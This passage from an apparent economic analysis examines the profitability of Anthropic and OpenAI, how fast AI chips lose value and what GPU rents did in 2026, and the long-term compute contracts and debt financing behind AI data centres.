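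Anthropic's figures strongly support the growth view when gross profit is compared with the previous year's development spending. Its gross profit in the first half of 2026 was $13.9 billion, while all the compute it used in 2025, including compute for serving customers, cost about $7.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that all of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, including staff, came to $9.7 billion, which is still well below that gross profit. Anthropic has very probably earned back what it spent on development in 2025, even though some of the sales came from older models.

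OpenAI's return looks much lower. If its gross margin stayed at 39%, OpenAI had about $8.7 billion left after serving costs from its revenue of $22.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In 2025 it paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development. Another quarter like the third would bring gross profit for 2026 to $12.6 billion. That would cover the Microsoft payment, but not the $15 billion that Sevilla and colleagues estimate OpenAI spent on development in total. Their estimate is probably too low, because it includes only $8.3 billion for compute, less than OpenAI paid Microsoft.

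| | Earlier development spending | Gross profit in 2026 | Gross profit per dollar spent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | less than $9.7 billion in 2025 | $13.9 billion in half a year | more than $1.40 |
| OpenAI | at least $15 billion in 2025 | about $12.6 billion in a full year | at most $0.84 |

On these figures, OpenAI's development spending in 2025 will not have earned back its cost after a year. It may still do so later, and the result would be better if gross margin has risen since the spring. But at this return OpenAI would lose money even if it kept its development spending constant, so growth in that spending does not fully explain its losses. OpenAI is closer to the position sceptics describe, in which investors cover the shortfall in revenue from customers.

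Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money, so its current accounts give little support to the over-commitment view. But that view is mainly about future bills, and a few good quarters do not refute it. Anthropic has signed contracts sized for a far larger business than it has now.

The rivalry view is harder to test with either company's figures. Anthropic paid a steep premium for compute in the quarter when OpenAI released Astra. It could have done so because it would fall behind if it waited, or because it had too few chips to serve its customers. Knowing how it divided the $5.0 billion between serving customers and research would help to distinguish these explanations, since a shortage of capacity for existing customers is a weak reason to spend more on the next model.

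### What further quarters could show

Anthropic's results for the next two or three quarters should show whether the third quarter was an exception. If cheaper capacity replaces the short-term compute and the ratio returns to about 2, the loss came mostly from having ordered too little compute. A ratio below 1.5 after the expensive contracts had ended would be much more worrying, because it would mean revenue was no longer keeping up with ordinary compute spending.

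Gross margin will be a poor early warning. If usage doesn't change, a 20% price cut lowers an 85% margin only to 81%, but it removes a fifth of the revenue that pays for development. In the first half of 2026, a cut that size would have added $3.3 billion to Anthropic's operating loss. Revenue and the number of tokens sold would show the effect sooner.

For OpenAI, the gross margin matters more because it has further to rise. On third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, a margin of 70% would leave $7.0 billion, less than OpenAI spent on development in the first quarter. OpenAI would need a margin of 85%, the same as Anthropic's, to roughly match that spending, and would then have nothing left for marketing or administration. Advertising could raise the margin, since it would bring in revenue from users whose inference OpenAI already pays for.

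OpenAI's forecast for 2027 offers another test of the growth and rivalry views. Burning $40 billion instead of $45 billion would be a small reduction, but if revenue doubled, the burn per dollar of revenue would fall by more than half. That would fit the growth view only if OpenAI were still releasing competitive models. The rivalry view would explain the result better if OpenAI achieved it by cutting development and then lost customers.

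## How long AI chips keep their value

How fast chips lose value matters to developers that rent them as well as to those that own them, because owners include the loss in the rent. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks down and nobody can repair it. Its economic life ends when newer chips make it not worth running. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the price. The owner chooses the accounting life when it buys the chip, before anyone knows the economic one. For $30 billion of servers, the choice has these effects:

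| Accounting life | Depreciation per year | Value still on the books after three years |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 years | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| 5 years | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| 3 years | $10 billion | 0 |

The owner pays $30 billion whatever lifespan it assumes for the servers. But if it assumes six years and they stop earning after three, it will have overstated its profit by $5 billion a year and will then have to write off the remaining $15 billion.

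Whether an owner assumes its servers last three years or six affects its profits when its spending is growing. An owner that buys $30 billion of servers one year, $60 billion the next and $120 billion the year after records $35 billion of depreciation in the third year if it assumes six years, and $70 billion if it assumes three. If it bought $30 billion of servers every year, depreciation would eventually be $30 billion a year under either assumption, made up of six years' purchases at $5 billion each or three years' purchases at $10 billion each.

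### How often chips fail

AI chips often break down, but breakdowns seem unlikely to determine how long they keep their value. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that faulty chips or chip memory had interrupted a training run on 16,384 H100s 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of the chips a year, or 38% in five years. Many faults need only a restart or a repair, so the real losses are lower. Microsoft rented out servers with Nvidia's K80, a chip from 2014, until 2023, and servers with the V100, from 2017, until 2025.

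### When an old chip is worth running

An owner has already paid for the chip, so they should keep running it as long as the rent exceeds the cost of power and upkeep. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but the site needs about 1.7 kilowatts per chip with the overheads in Epoch AI's cost model. That power costs 14 cents an hour, and maintenance and other operating costs raise the total to about 21 cents. In early September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on Ornn, a platform for trading compute (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The rent could have fallen by more than 90% before it made sense to switch the chip off.

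The test is stricter at a site with no spare power, because an old chip may be using power that could run a newer one. The table shows what a megawatt of site power would earn in a year if every chip were rented around the clock. The H200 is a later version of the H100 with more memory, and both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell, and draws about 1,000 watts. The November rents are Ornn's, as reported by SpaceX资讯 (2026) in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*.

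| | Rent per hour, early September | Income per megawatt | Rent per hour, late November | Income per megawatt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| H100 | $3.28 | $16.8 million | – | – |
| H200 | $4.56 | $23.4 million | $6.53 | $33.5 million |
| B200 | $6.75 | $24.2 million | $9.07 | $32.6 million |

In Epoch AI's model, new servers and networking cost about $4.1 million a year per megawatt of site power. At September's rents, replacing H100s with B200s would have brought in $7.4 million more, enough to justify the upgrade if the owner could get the B200s and the building could cool them. Replacing H200s would have brought in only $0.8 million more. By late November, the H200 earned slightly more per megawatt than the B200.

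Those rents are hard to explain by the chips' performance. Patel of SemiAnalysis says Blackwell performs about 30 times as well as Hopper in the best-tuned deployments, according to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*. If tenants paid only for work done and a B200 did 30 times as much as an H100, an H100 would have been worth about 23 cents an hour in September, barely more than its running costs. Most work gains far less from the newer chip. If a B200 did four times as much work per watt, an H100 would have been worth about $1.18 an hour on the same basis. That is still little more than a third of the actual rent, which suggests that old chips have kept their value largely because new ones were scarce.

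Nvidia now releases a new product every year. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin began shipping in volume in 2026 and that Nvidia plans to follow it with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Hyperscalers had Vera Rubin running in about a month, half the time they needed for the first Blackwell systems. An owner that buys chips in 2026 and assumes a six-year life is therefore betting that they can compete with several later products.

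### The lives that companies assume

At the end of 2021, four of the largest owners assumed a four-year life for their servers, and all four later lengthened it. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, has assumed six years since 2023. The table shows the assumed lives in 2025. The figures cover ordinary servers as well as those with AI chips.

| | End of 2021 | 2025 | Changes in between |
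|---|---:|---:|---|
| Amazon | 4 years | 5 or 6 years | 5 in 2022, 6 in 2024, back to 5 for some servers in 2025 |
| Microsoft | 4 years | up to 6 years | 6 from July 2022 |
| Alphabet | 4 years | 6 years | 6 from January 2023 |
| Meta | 4 years | 5.5 years | 4.5 and then 5 by 2023, 5.5 from January 2025 |
| CoreWeave | – | 6 years | 6 from January 2023 |

Amazon shortened the estimated useful life of some equipment in the same month that Meta lengthened its estimate. Amazon made the change because AI technology was developing faster, and expected it to reduce operating profit for 2025 by about $0.7 billion. Meta expected its change to reduce depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The two companies reached different conclusions, perhaps partly because they use their older servers differently.

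### Burry's charge and the replies

Michael Burry, a short seller known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, claimed in 2025 that big technology companies were inflating their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years. His reason was that Nvidia's chips have a product cycle of only two or three years. In a post on X that November, he called the practice a common modern fraud. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, leaving Oracle's 2028 profit about 27% too high and Meta's about 21%.

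"Fraud" is a strong word for an estimate that companies publish, since investors who disagree with the assumed life can redo the calculation. But the sums involved have grown since Burry wrote. TrendForce expects large cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026. If 63% of that goes on servers and networking, depreciation on that year's purchases is about $100 billion a year over six years, or $200 billion a year over three.

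Nvidia's main reply was that its old chips were still in heavy use. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told investors in November 2025 that A100s shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization", according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. She credited improvements in Nvidia's software. Nvidia launched the A100 in May 2020, so the oldest were about five and a half years old. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, offered better evidence that month. He told CNBC that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, the company immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

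Burry answered that a chip can be in use without being profitable. He was right that full utilisation does not settle the question, since an A100 is worth running even if it earns only a few cents more than its electricity costs. Rents are better evidence, and in 2026 they weakened his case. According to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), Kress told investors on 17 November that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the old price. That figure describes only the best renewals, and Kress has an interest in promoting the chips because her company sells them. Still, almost nobody expected such prices. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had joked that once Blackwell was shipping in volume you wouldn't be able to give Hoppers away.

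### Rents and resale values in 2026

The price of renting an H100 on Ornn rose 22% in the month to early September, from $2.69 to $3.28, four years after the chip's launch. 정 attributes the rise to demand from companies that could not get enough newer chips.

Rental prices for the same chip can differ depending on the measure used. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised price came from only 36 listings. The 29% gap between the two measures is larger than many of the price changes people cite in this dispute.

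Resale prices are harder to follow because most sales of used AI servers are private. They should depend on the rent a buyer expects to earn. Suppose an old chip rents for $2.74 an hour, the rent falls 30% a year, and the buyer can keep it fully rented for three years. Power, upkeep and space cost about 46 cents an hour, based on Epoch AI's figures. At an interest rate of 8%, the chip is worth about $36,000. If the rent halves before the sale, the chip's value falls by about 65%, to about $13,000. The value falls more than the rent because the running costs stay the same.

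### The fall in November

At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Rents under multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks, according to a summary in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026). The report attributed this to new American export controls, which had temporarily left more chips in the United States, more expensive financing, and delays in building data centres. Burry responded that if the report was true, prices had only begun to fall.

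Other data also show a fall, though mostly a smaller one.

| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---:|---|
| The Information, multi-year contracts for some advanced chips | −30% to −40% | A few weeks |
| SpaceX's asking price for small Blackwell clusters | −20% to −35% | November |
| New three-to-five-year leases at the start-up Featherless AI | −20% | Compared with the October average |
| SemiAnalysis, contracts for B300 and GB300 | −10% | November |
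| Ornn, B300 | −24% | Mid-October to late November |
| Ornn, H200 | −16% | From 11 November to late November |
| Ornn, B200 | −9% | From 8 November to late November |

SemiAnalysis found the first monthly price decline on record for most of the GPU rental contracts it tracks, but did not attribute it to weaker demand. For most of 2026, few leases shorter than three years were traded, because large developers and hyperscalers had leased nearly all new capacity for five years. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) lists three sources of new supply identified by SemiAnalysis: more than 600 megawatts from partners in an Nvidia programme, about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had to give up under the export rules, and part of the 3 gigawatts that SpaceX is building. The earlier high prices may therefore have been partly due to the small number of sellers.

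Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that there were now two markets, with prices falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). SpaceX rents out chips, so Musk has an interest in high prices. But he was also looking to rent chips for inference, and would consider only GB300s that were already running, which is some evidence that immediately available capacity was still scarce.

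Rental prices for some chips also stopped falling almost immediately. In the week to 28 November, the B200's implied rental price rose 4.7% to $9.52 and prices for the H100 and H200 rose too, while the B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If that series is comparable with Ornn's, the B200 still cost about 40% more to rent than in early September.

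Nvidia's November results cannot settle the matter because they cover the quarter that ended on 25 October, before most of the declines in the table. Revenue was $115.8 billion, 20% more than in the previous quarter. Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, a rise of 12%, but secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the next quarter has an extra week. Weekly revenue would therefore rise only about 4%. Nvidia also raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, mainly to secure memory for several years. It evidently expects strong demand, but it would lose a great deal if that demand did not come.

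So The Information was right that rents were falling, though its figure is at the high end. The fall is weaker evidence for Burry's view that chips age quickly. If newer technology had been pushing out old chips, their rents should have fallen the most. Instead, the largest fall was for the B300, the newest chip in Ornn's figures. The H200 rented for 68% as much as a B200 in early September and 72% as much in late November. This looks more like a shortage easing than old chips becoming obsolete, though lower rents can make an owner's loans harder to repay in either case.

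### Who bears the loss

If a chip loses value early, whoever has promised to pay for its remaining years bears the loss first. Under a short lease, that is the owner. SpaceX's tenants can leave on 90 days' notice, and Parekh reports that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, $1.53 below the market price in late November. If SpaceX rented them all out at that price, it would earn about $670 million a year less than at the November price. Even so, $5 is more than it cost to rent an H200 in early September.

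A developer with a long lease bears the loss if chip rents fall. Suppose it has rented 10,000 chips for five years at $10 an hour each, or $876 million a year in total, and the market rent drops to $6.50. If it no longer needs the chips and sublets them all, it loses about $307 million a year. If it keeps using them, it pays 54% more than a rival that signed later. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) describes a start-up with revenue of tens of millions of dollars a month that is already reselling compute it cannot use. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said that others were quietly trying to do the same.

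Lenders lose money when a chip owner cannot repay its loans. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* points to the debts of neoclouds, young companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips. A neocloud that borrows $24 billion towards $30 billion of servers and repays the loan evenly over five years would still owe $14.4 billion after two years. If it then goes bankrupt and the servers sell for only $10 billion, its lenders lose $4.4 billion and its shareholders lose everything they put in. If it instead has a solvent customer on a long lease, the lenders may lose nothing, even though the servers have lost just as much value.

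Cheaper chips can also help a frontier developer. If the short-term compute that Anthropic rented in the third quarter of 2026 became 20% cheaper, the company would save $1.0 billion a quarter, more than its operating loss in that quarter. The saving would be smaller if Musk is right that large clusters are still getting more expensive, and Anthropic's bills under its long contracts would not fall. A surplus of chips could therefore make a cautious developer profitable and ruin one that had ordered too much.

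### Prices that would settle the dispute

A useful price series would follow one type of chip from its first lease to its last, using actual transactions. It would compare leases with the same length, cluster size and type of network, and record how many hours the chips were not rented. Otherwise, a change in the kind of lease people sign can look like a change in the value of the chip.

Anyone could use such a series to test a six-year accounting life. Suppose a chip costs $36,000, including its share of the server and network. After three years its book value is $18,000, which the owner has to recover over the next three. That requires 68 cents an hour on top of the 46 cents for power, upkeep and space, so the rent has to average at least $1.14 an hour. If the chip is rented only 70% of the time and its running costs stay the same, the rent has to average $1.63.

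The H100 looks likely to pass this test. If it were rented out for a whole year at $2.74 an hour, it would bring in about $20,000 after running costs, more than the full $18,000. Burry's estimate therefore looks too pessimistic for Hopper chips that their owners could rent out again at 2026 prices.

Chips bought in 2026 are a harder case, because their owners paid for them during a shortage and may have to rent them out during a surplus. Parekh reports that JPMorgan forecasts shipments of 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026. If those chips arrive and the ratio of old chips' rents to new chips' rents stays about the same, a useful life of five or six years will look reasonable. If tenants start to pay for how much work a chip can do, rents for Hopper chips could fall towards their running costs within a year or two, and owners would have good reason to expect the same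 for Blackwell.

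## Contracts signed years ahead and who pays for them

Developers accept the risk that chip rents will fall because they have to order compute before they know how much they will sell. Anthropic orders it 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, and a one-gigawatt site can take more than three years to build. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom for five years, but some of its agreements for buildings and power run for 20. Some of these agreements also make it pay for the gas for on-site generators, with no cap on the price. If Anthropic no longer needed a site with a 20-year agreement when the first chip lease ended, it would still owe 15 years of payments.

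Anthropic tries to limit this risk by committing to data centre buildings early and to chips later. The buildings take longer to obtain, while the chips cost more and lose value faster, so Anthropic can delay the larger commitment until it knows more about demand. A developer that needs capacity sooner has to pay the market price. Short-term compute, which costs Anthropic much more than compute under its long contracts, made up half of its compute bill in the third quarter of 2026.

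### When the forecast is too high

In February 2026, Amodei explained to Dwarkesh Patel the danger of ordering too much compute. Anthropic had started the year with annualised revenue of about $10 billion. If that kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To be ready, Anthropic would have had to order $5 trillion of compute, to be supplied at $1 trillion a year for five years from the end of 2027.

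| Growth in 2026 and 2027 | Annualised revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against the compute bill |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tenfold each year | $1,000 billion | 0 |
| 8.9-fold each year | about $800 billion | about $200 billion |
| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

In Amodei's fatal case, revenue is $800 billion. Anthropic would have multiplied its sales by 80 in two years and still be $200 billion a year short, before paying any staff. All the money it raised from its November 2026 share listing would have covered the gap for about seven months.

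Most companies that sell 20% less than planned can buy fewer materials, but a developer with fixed contracts owes the same amount whatever it sells. It could try to sublet the chips, though rents would probably be low after a shortfall that large.

Amodei's example leaves no room for error, because the compute bill equals the expected revenue. Anthropic's costs other than compute were about a third of revenue in the third quarter, excluding the $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. If that share holds, a developer that commits to compute worth half its expected revenue can fall 25% short of that revenue before it makes an operating loss. If compute is 58% of expected revenue, as it was for Anthropic that quarter, the developer can fall only 13% short.

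Dwarkesh Patel objected that a rival might buy the trillion dollars of compute. Amodei agreed that the rival would gain something, but said it might go bankrupt first. Rivalry therefore pushes a developer to order more compute only up to the point where a bad forecast could bankrupt it.

### When the forecast is too low

So far Anthropic has erred by buying too little compute. It told investors that it had underestimated its needs and that customers had consistently wanted more than it could supply. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue was $80 billion at the end of October, which suggests that the tenfold growth Amodei would not bet on nearly happened in 2026.

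Anthropic earned at least $5.40 for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. When it turned customers away for lack of compute, it therefore lost about $4.40 in gross profit for each dollar it would have spent serving them. A dollar of compute that nobody needed would have cost it $1. A company that balanced these two losses using a standard rule for ordering stock would order enough compute to meet demand about four times out of five.

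Amodei is far more cautious than that. At the DealBook Summit business conference in December 2025, he said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Growth should turn out higher about nine times out of ten. One reason for such caution is that the rule treats every lost dollar alike, but losses that bankrupted Anthropic would also cost it all its future profits.

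The option to rent compute at short notice is another reason to order less in advance. If Anthropic can fill a gap by paying a 50% premium, each dollar of compute it didn't order ahead costs only 50 cents extra. Under the same rule, it should then order enough to meet demand in about one case in three and rent the rest when the customers arrive. This works only while someone has capacity to rent out. Otherwise, Anthropic has to turn customers away, and some of them may stay with a competitor.

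### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion in the prospectus it amended on 2 November 2026, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. It expects about $447.5 billion to fall due by the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The total excludes a further $150–175 billion because those agreements have no fixed price. Most of that is for Google's AI chips, which suppliers are to deliver between 2028 and 2031. On 10 November, Anthropic raised the main total to $900.9 billion.

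Anthropic can leave some of the largest agreements much more easily than others. The Broadcom figure comes from an earlier draft of the prospectus.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
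| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| Broadcom and related lessors | about $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

The Google and Amazon agreements are take-or-pay contracts. If Anthropic bought only $90 billion of the $110 billion of computing it has committed to buy from Amazon, it would still owe the other $20 billion. Under the terms given in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), the SpaceX agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, so leaving them would save about $37 billion a year. SpaceX can also end the agreements by giving notice, which would be awkward for Anthropic if compute were still scarce.

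About $213.8 billion of the total is in agreements that can be terminated or that begin only if certain conditions are met. The other $681.6 billion, or 76%, is firm. Earlier figures were similar. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that a September draft covered $518 billion with six partners, and that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of this or would owe it regardless of use. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) uses a narrower count and lists $441.7 billion of $671.5 billion, or 66%, as non-cancellable. As Zinner points out, a right to payment does not guarantee that Anthropic will have the money.

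Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Kahn reports that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that customers in total had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases at the end of June. That is less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic now offers cheaper tokens to businesses that sign for several years with a minimum spend, which passes some of the risk on to them.

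The mismatch is unlikely to hurt Anthropic soon. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that at the end of September the company held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and owed $69.8 billion over the next twelve months. With the proceeds of the November share sale, it had roughly $250 billion, enough for more than three years of payments at that rate, although the payments will rise.

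### What OpenAI's totals measure

OpenAI has not published its contracts, and the totals reported in the press measure different things. Where a figure covers a known period, the table also gives the yearly average.

| Total | What it measures | Average per year |
|---:|---|---:|
| $665 billion | Commitments at the end of 2025 | – |
| $600 billion | Target for compute spending by 2030, given to investors in February 2026 | about $120 billion |
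| $856 billion | Planned spending on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, in a July 2026 presentation | $171 billion |
| about $750 billion | Expected compute spending over three and a half years | $214 billion |

The first figure covers promises in place on a given date, while the others are plans, which OpenAI can change without breaking a contract. The rise from $600 billion to $856 billion may also be smaller than it looks. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, notes that the later figure includes infrastructure, which the earlier one may have left out. Although smaller, the $750 billion figure implies faster spending than the $856 billion one.

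AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts, including optional amounts. About $300 billion is for Oracle and $250 billion for Microsoft. Most cancellation terms are unknown, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the total is firm, a figure that is 76% for Anthropic.

The July presentation also forecast a cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, less than the $305 billion OpenAI had projected in May. Stan explains that partners pay for much of the construction, so planned spending can rise while OpenAI's own cash burn falls. OpenAI still has to repay those partners through its later bills.

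Most of the money in OpenAI's plan comes from customers. The company expects revenue to grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. At a constant growth rate, revenue would total about $760 billion over the five years. If that growth started a year late, the total would be $314 billion lower, a difference larger than the entire projected cash burn. Serving fewer customers would save some money only if OpenAI could also cut its compute bill.

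### Share sales and the hyperscalers' cash

Selling shares is the safest way for a developer to raise money, because shareholders cannot demand it back. Anthropic's listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, at a share price above the range it had first proposed (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received $91.6 billion from the public offering, more than the $81.3 billion first reported, mainly because the banks used an option to buy extra shares. Seven suppliers and partners, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price.

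OpenAI found investors harder to persuade. At the end of October it cut its funding round target from $30 billion to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. In early December it was still struggling to close the round because investors doubted the valuation, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*.

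Hyperscalers can pay for data centres with cash from their other businesses, such as advertising and online retail, and recover it slowly through rent. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year, while those three and Meta spent $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Even Google does not fund all of its spending from its own cash flow. By June it had announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

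### Borrowing through a separate company

Lenders can also pay for chips that neither a developer nor a hyperscaler wants to buy outright. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement, which supplies Anthropic with more than one gigawatt of Google's chips. A company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the racks of chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the rent. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the amount they have lent is never much more than the value of the equipment they can seize.

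The lenders fall into three groups:

| Group | Loan | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---:|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. If the full $34.5 billion is still outstanding and the racks sell for $15 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders receive all the proceeds, and Broadcom pays them the other $15 billion they are owed. The B lenders lose their $4.5 billion. Broadcom's exposure has a reported limit of $29 billion, so even the A1 and A2 lenders could lose some money if the racks were almost worthless.

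The A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders do, which saves the borrower up to $660 million a year on $24 billion of debt. Epoch AI warns that this figure overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first.

The buildings have separate financing. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. They rent it to Fluidstack, a data centre operator, which supplies it to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

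### A supplier that finances its own customer

Some suppliers go further and give a developer money that it can spend with them. Critics call these deals circular. According to Zinner's account of the prospectus, Amazon's agreement with Anthropic works as follows.

1. In April 2026, Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares, and Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing over ten years.
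2. Amazon builds data centres and hands over capacity. As the companies reach agreed milestones, Anthropic can draw up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion. Amazon receives shares in return, or interest-free notes once it owns 12% of the company.
3. Anthropic pays Amazon for the computing. It can use Amazon's own money to do so.
4. Amazon records the payments as cloud revenue. It also counts Anthropic's remaining commitment in its backlog of signed orders, and the $110 billion is equal to about 19% of that backlog.

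Suppose Anthropic draws $5 billion of investment from Amazon and spends all of it on Amazon's computing. Amazon gets the $5 billion back but has to pay to run the data centre. It reports $5 billion of revenue and owns more of Anthropic. In effect, it has exchanged computing for shares. If the shares keep their value, this is much like an ordinary sale, but if they become worthless, Amazon has given the computing away.

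Only part of the spending can be circular in this way. Amazon's $20 billion is 18% of the minimum Anthropic must pay Amazon, so at least 82% must come from customers or other investors. Google bought $10 billion of shares under a similar agreement and offered up to $20 billion more. Together, these would come to about a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to pay Google.

Broadcom has agreed to let Anthropic defer up to $42 billion of rent for chips by issuing notes instead of paying cash, and adds the 9% annual interest to the debt every quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. At that rate, $1 billion of rent left unpaid for five years grows to $1.56 billion.

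Funding from suppliers may be hardest to get when a developer needs it most. Google can defer some of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends on capacity milestones. If Anthropic's sales fell, it could lose access to this funding just as its fixed bills became harder to pay. Its suppliers would lose a customer and part of their investment at the same time.

### Whether finance limits the growth of compute

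On 12 August 2026, Epoch AI argued that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Lenders supplied nearly $50 billion for chips and buildings that Anthropic planned when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and much of the financing was in place before its sales took off. Some lenders did this without Broadcom's protection. Epoch AI expected that developers would be able to borrow far more as they grew, and that lenders would become more comfortable once the first loans performed well.

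Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure on a much larger scale, financing more than 20 gigawatts by 2028 for developers including OpenAI. At the first deal's price of up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt, the chips alone would require about $690 billion of debt. On the same terms, Broadcom's guarantees could reach $580 billion. One successful deal is weak evidence that lenders would accept a supplier's guarantee of that size.

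Nvidia has since become more cautious about such promises. Nine days after Epoch AI's article, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that Nvidia had cut its proposed initial guarantee for an OpenAI site in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion. Nvidia had already replaced a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI with a $30 billion stake (Tech Times, *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*, 2026). At the end of October, shares in AI companies fell sharply as investors questioned the returns on data centres, and several large technology companies announced capital expenditure below analysts' estimates (*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*, 2026).

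Yet less than three weeks later, Anthropic sold its shares for more than it had first asked. Epoch AI's argument, which it based on Anthropic, has therefore held up well for that company, but it looks weaker for OpenAI, which needs far more outside money. At the average cash burn in OpenAI's July plan, $20 billion would last a little over four months. Even so, backers who object to a valuation of $1.25 trillion might invest at a lower one. OpenAI's difficulty shows only that raising money has become more expensive for it.

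### How much growth the contracts require

If Anthropic's other costs stay at a third of revenue, again excluding donation charges, it needs revenue of 1.5 times its compute bill to break even. The table applies this ratio to Anthropic's commitments, spreading the payments evenly from October 2026 to the end of 2030 and treating them as running costs.

| What Anthropic pays for | Payments per year | Revenue needed per year |
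|---|---:|---:|
| Only firm commitments | $55 billion | $82 billion |
| All commitments in the $895.4 billion total | $105 billion | $158 billion |
| Those, plus $175 billion outside the total | $146 billion | $220 billion |

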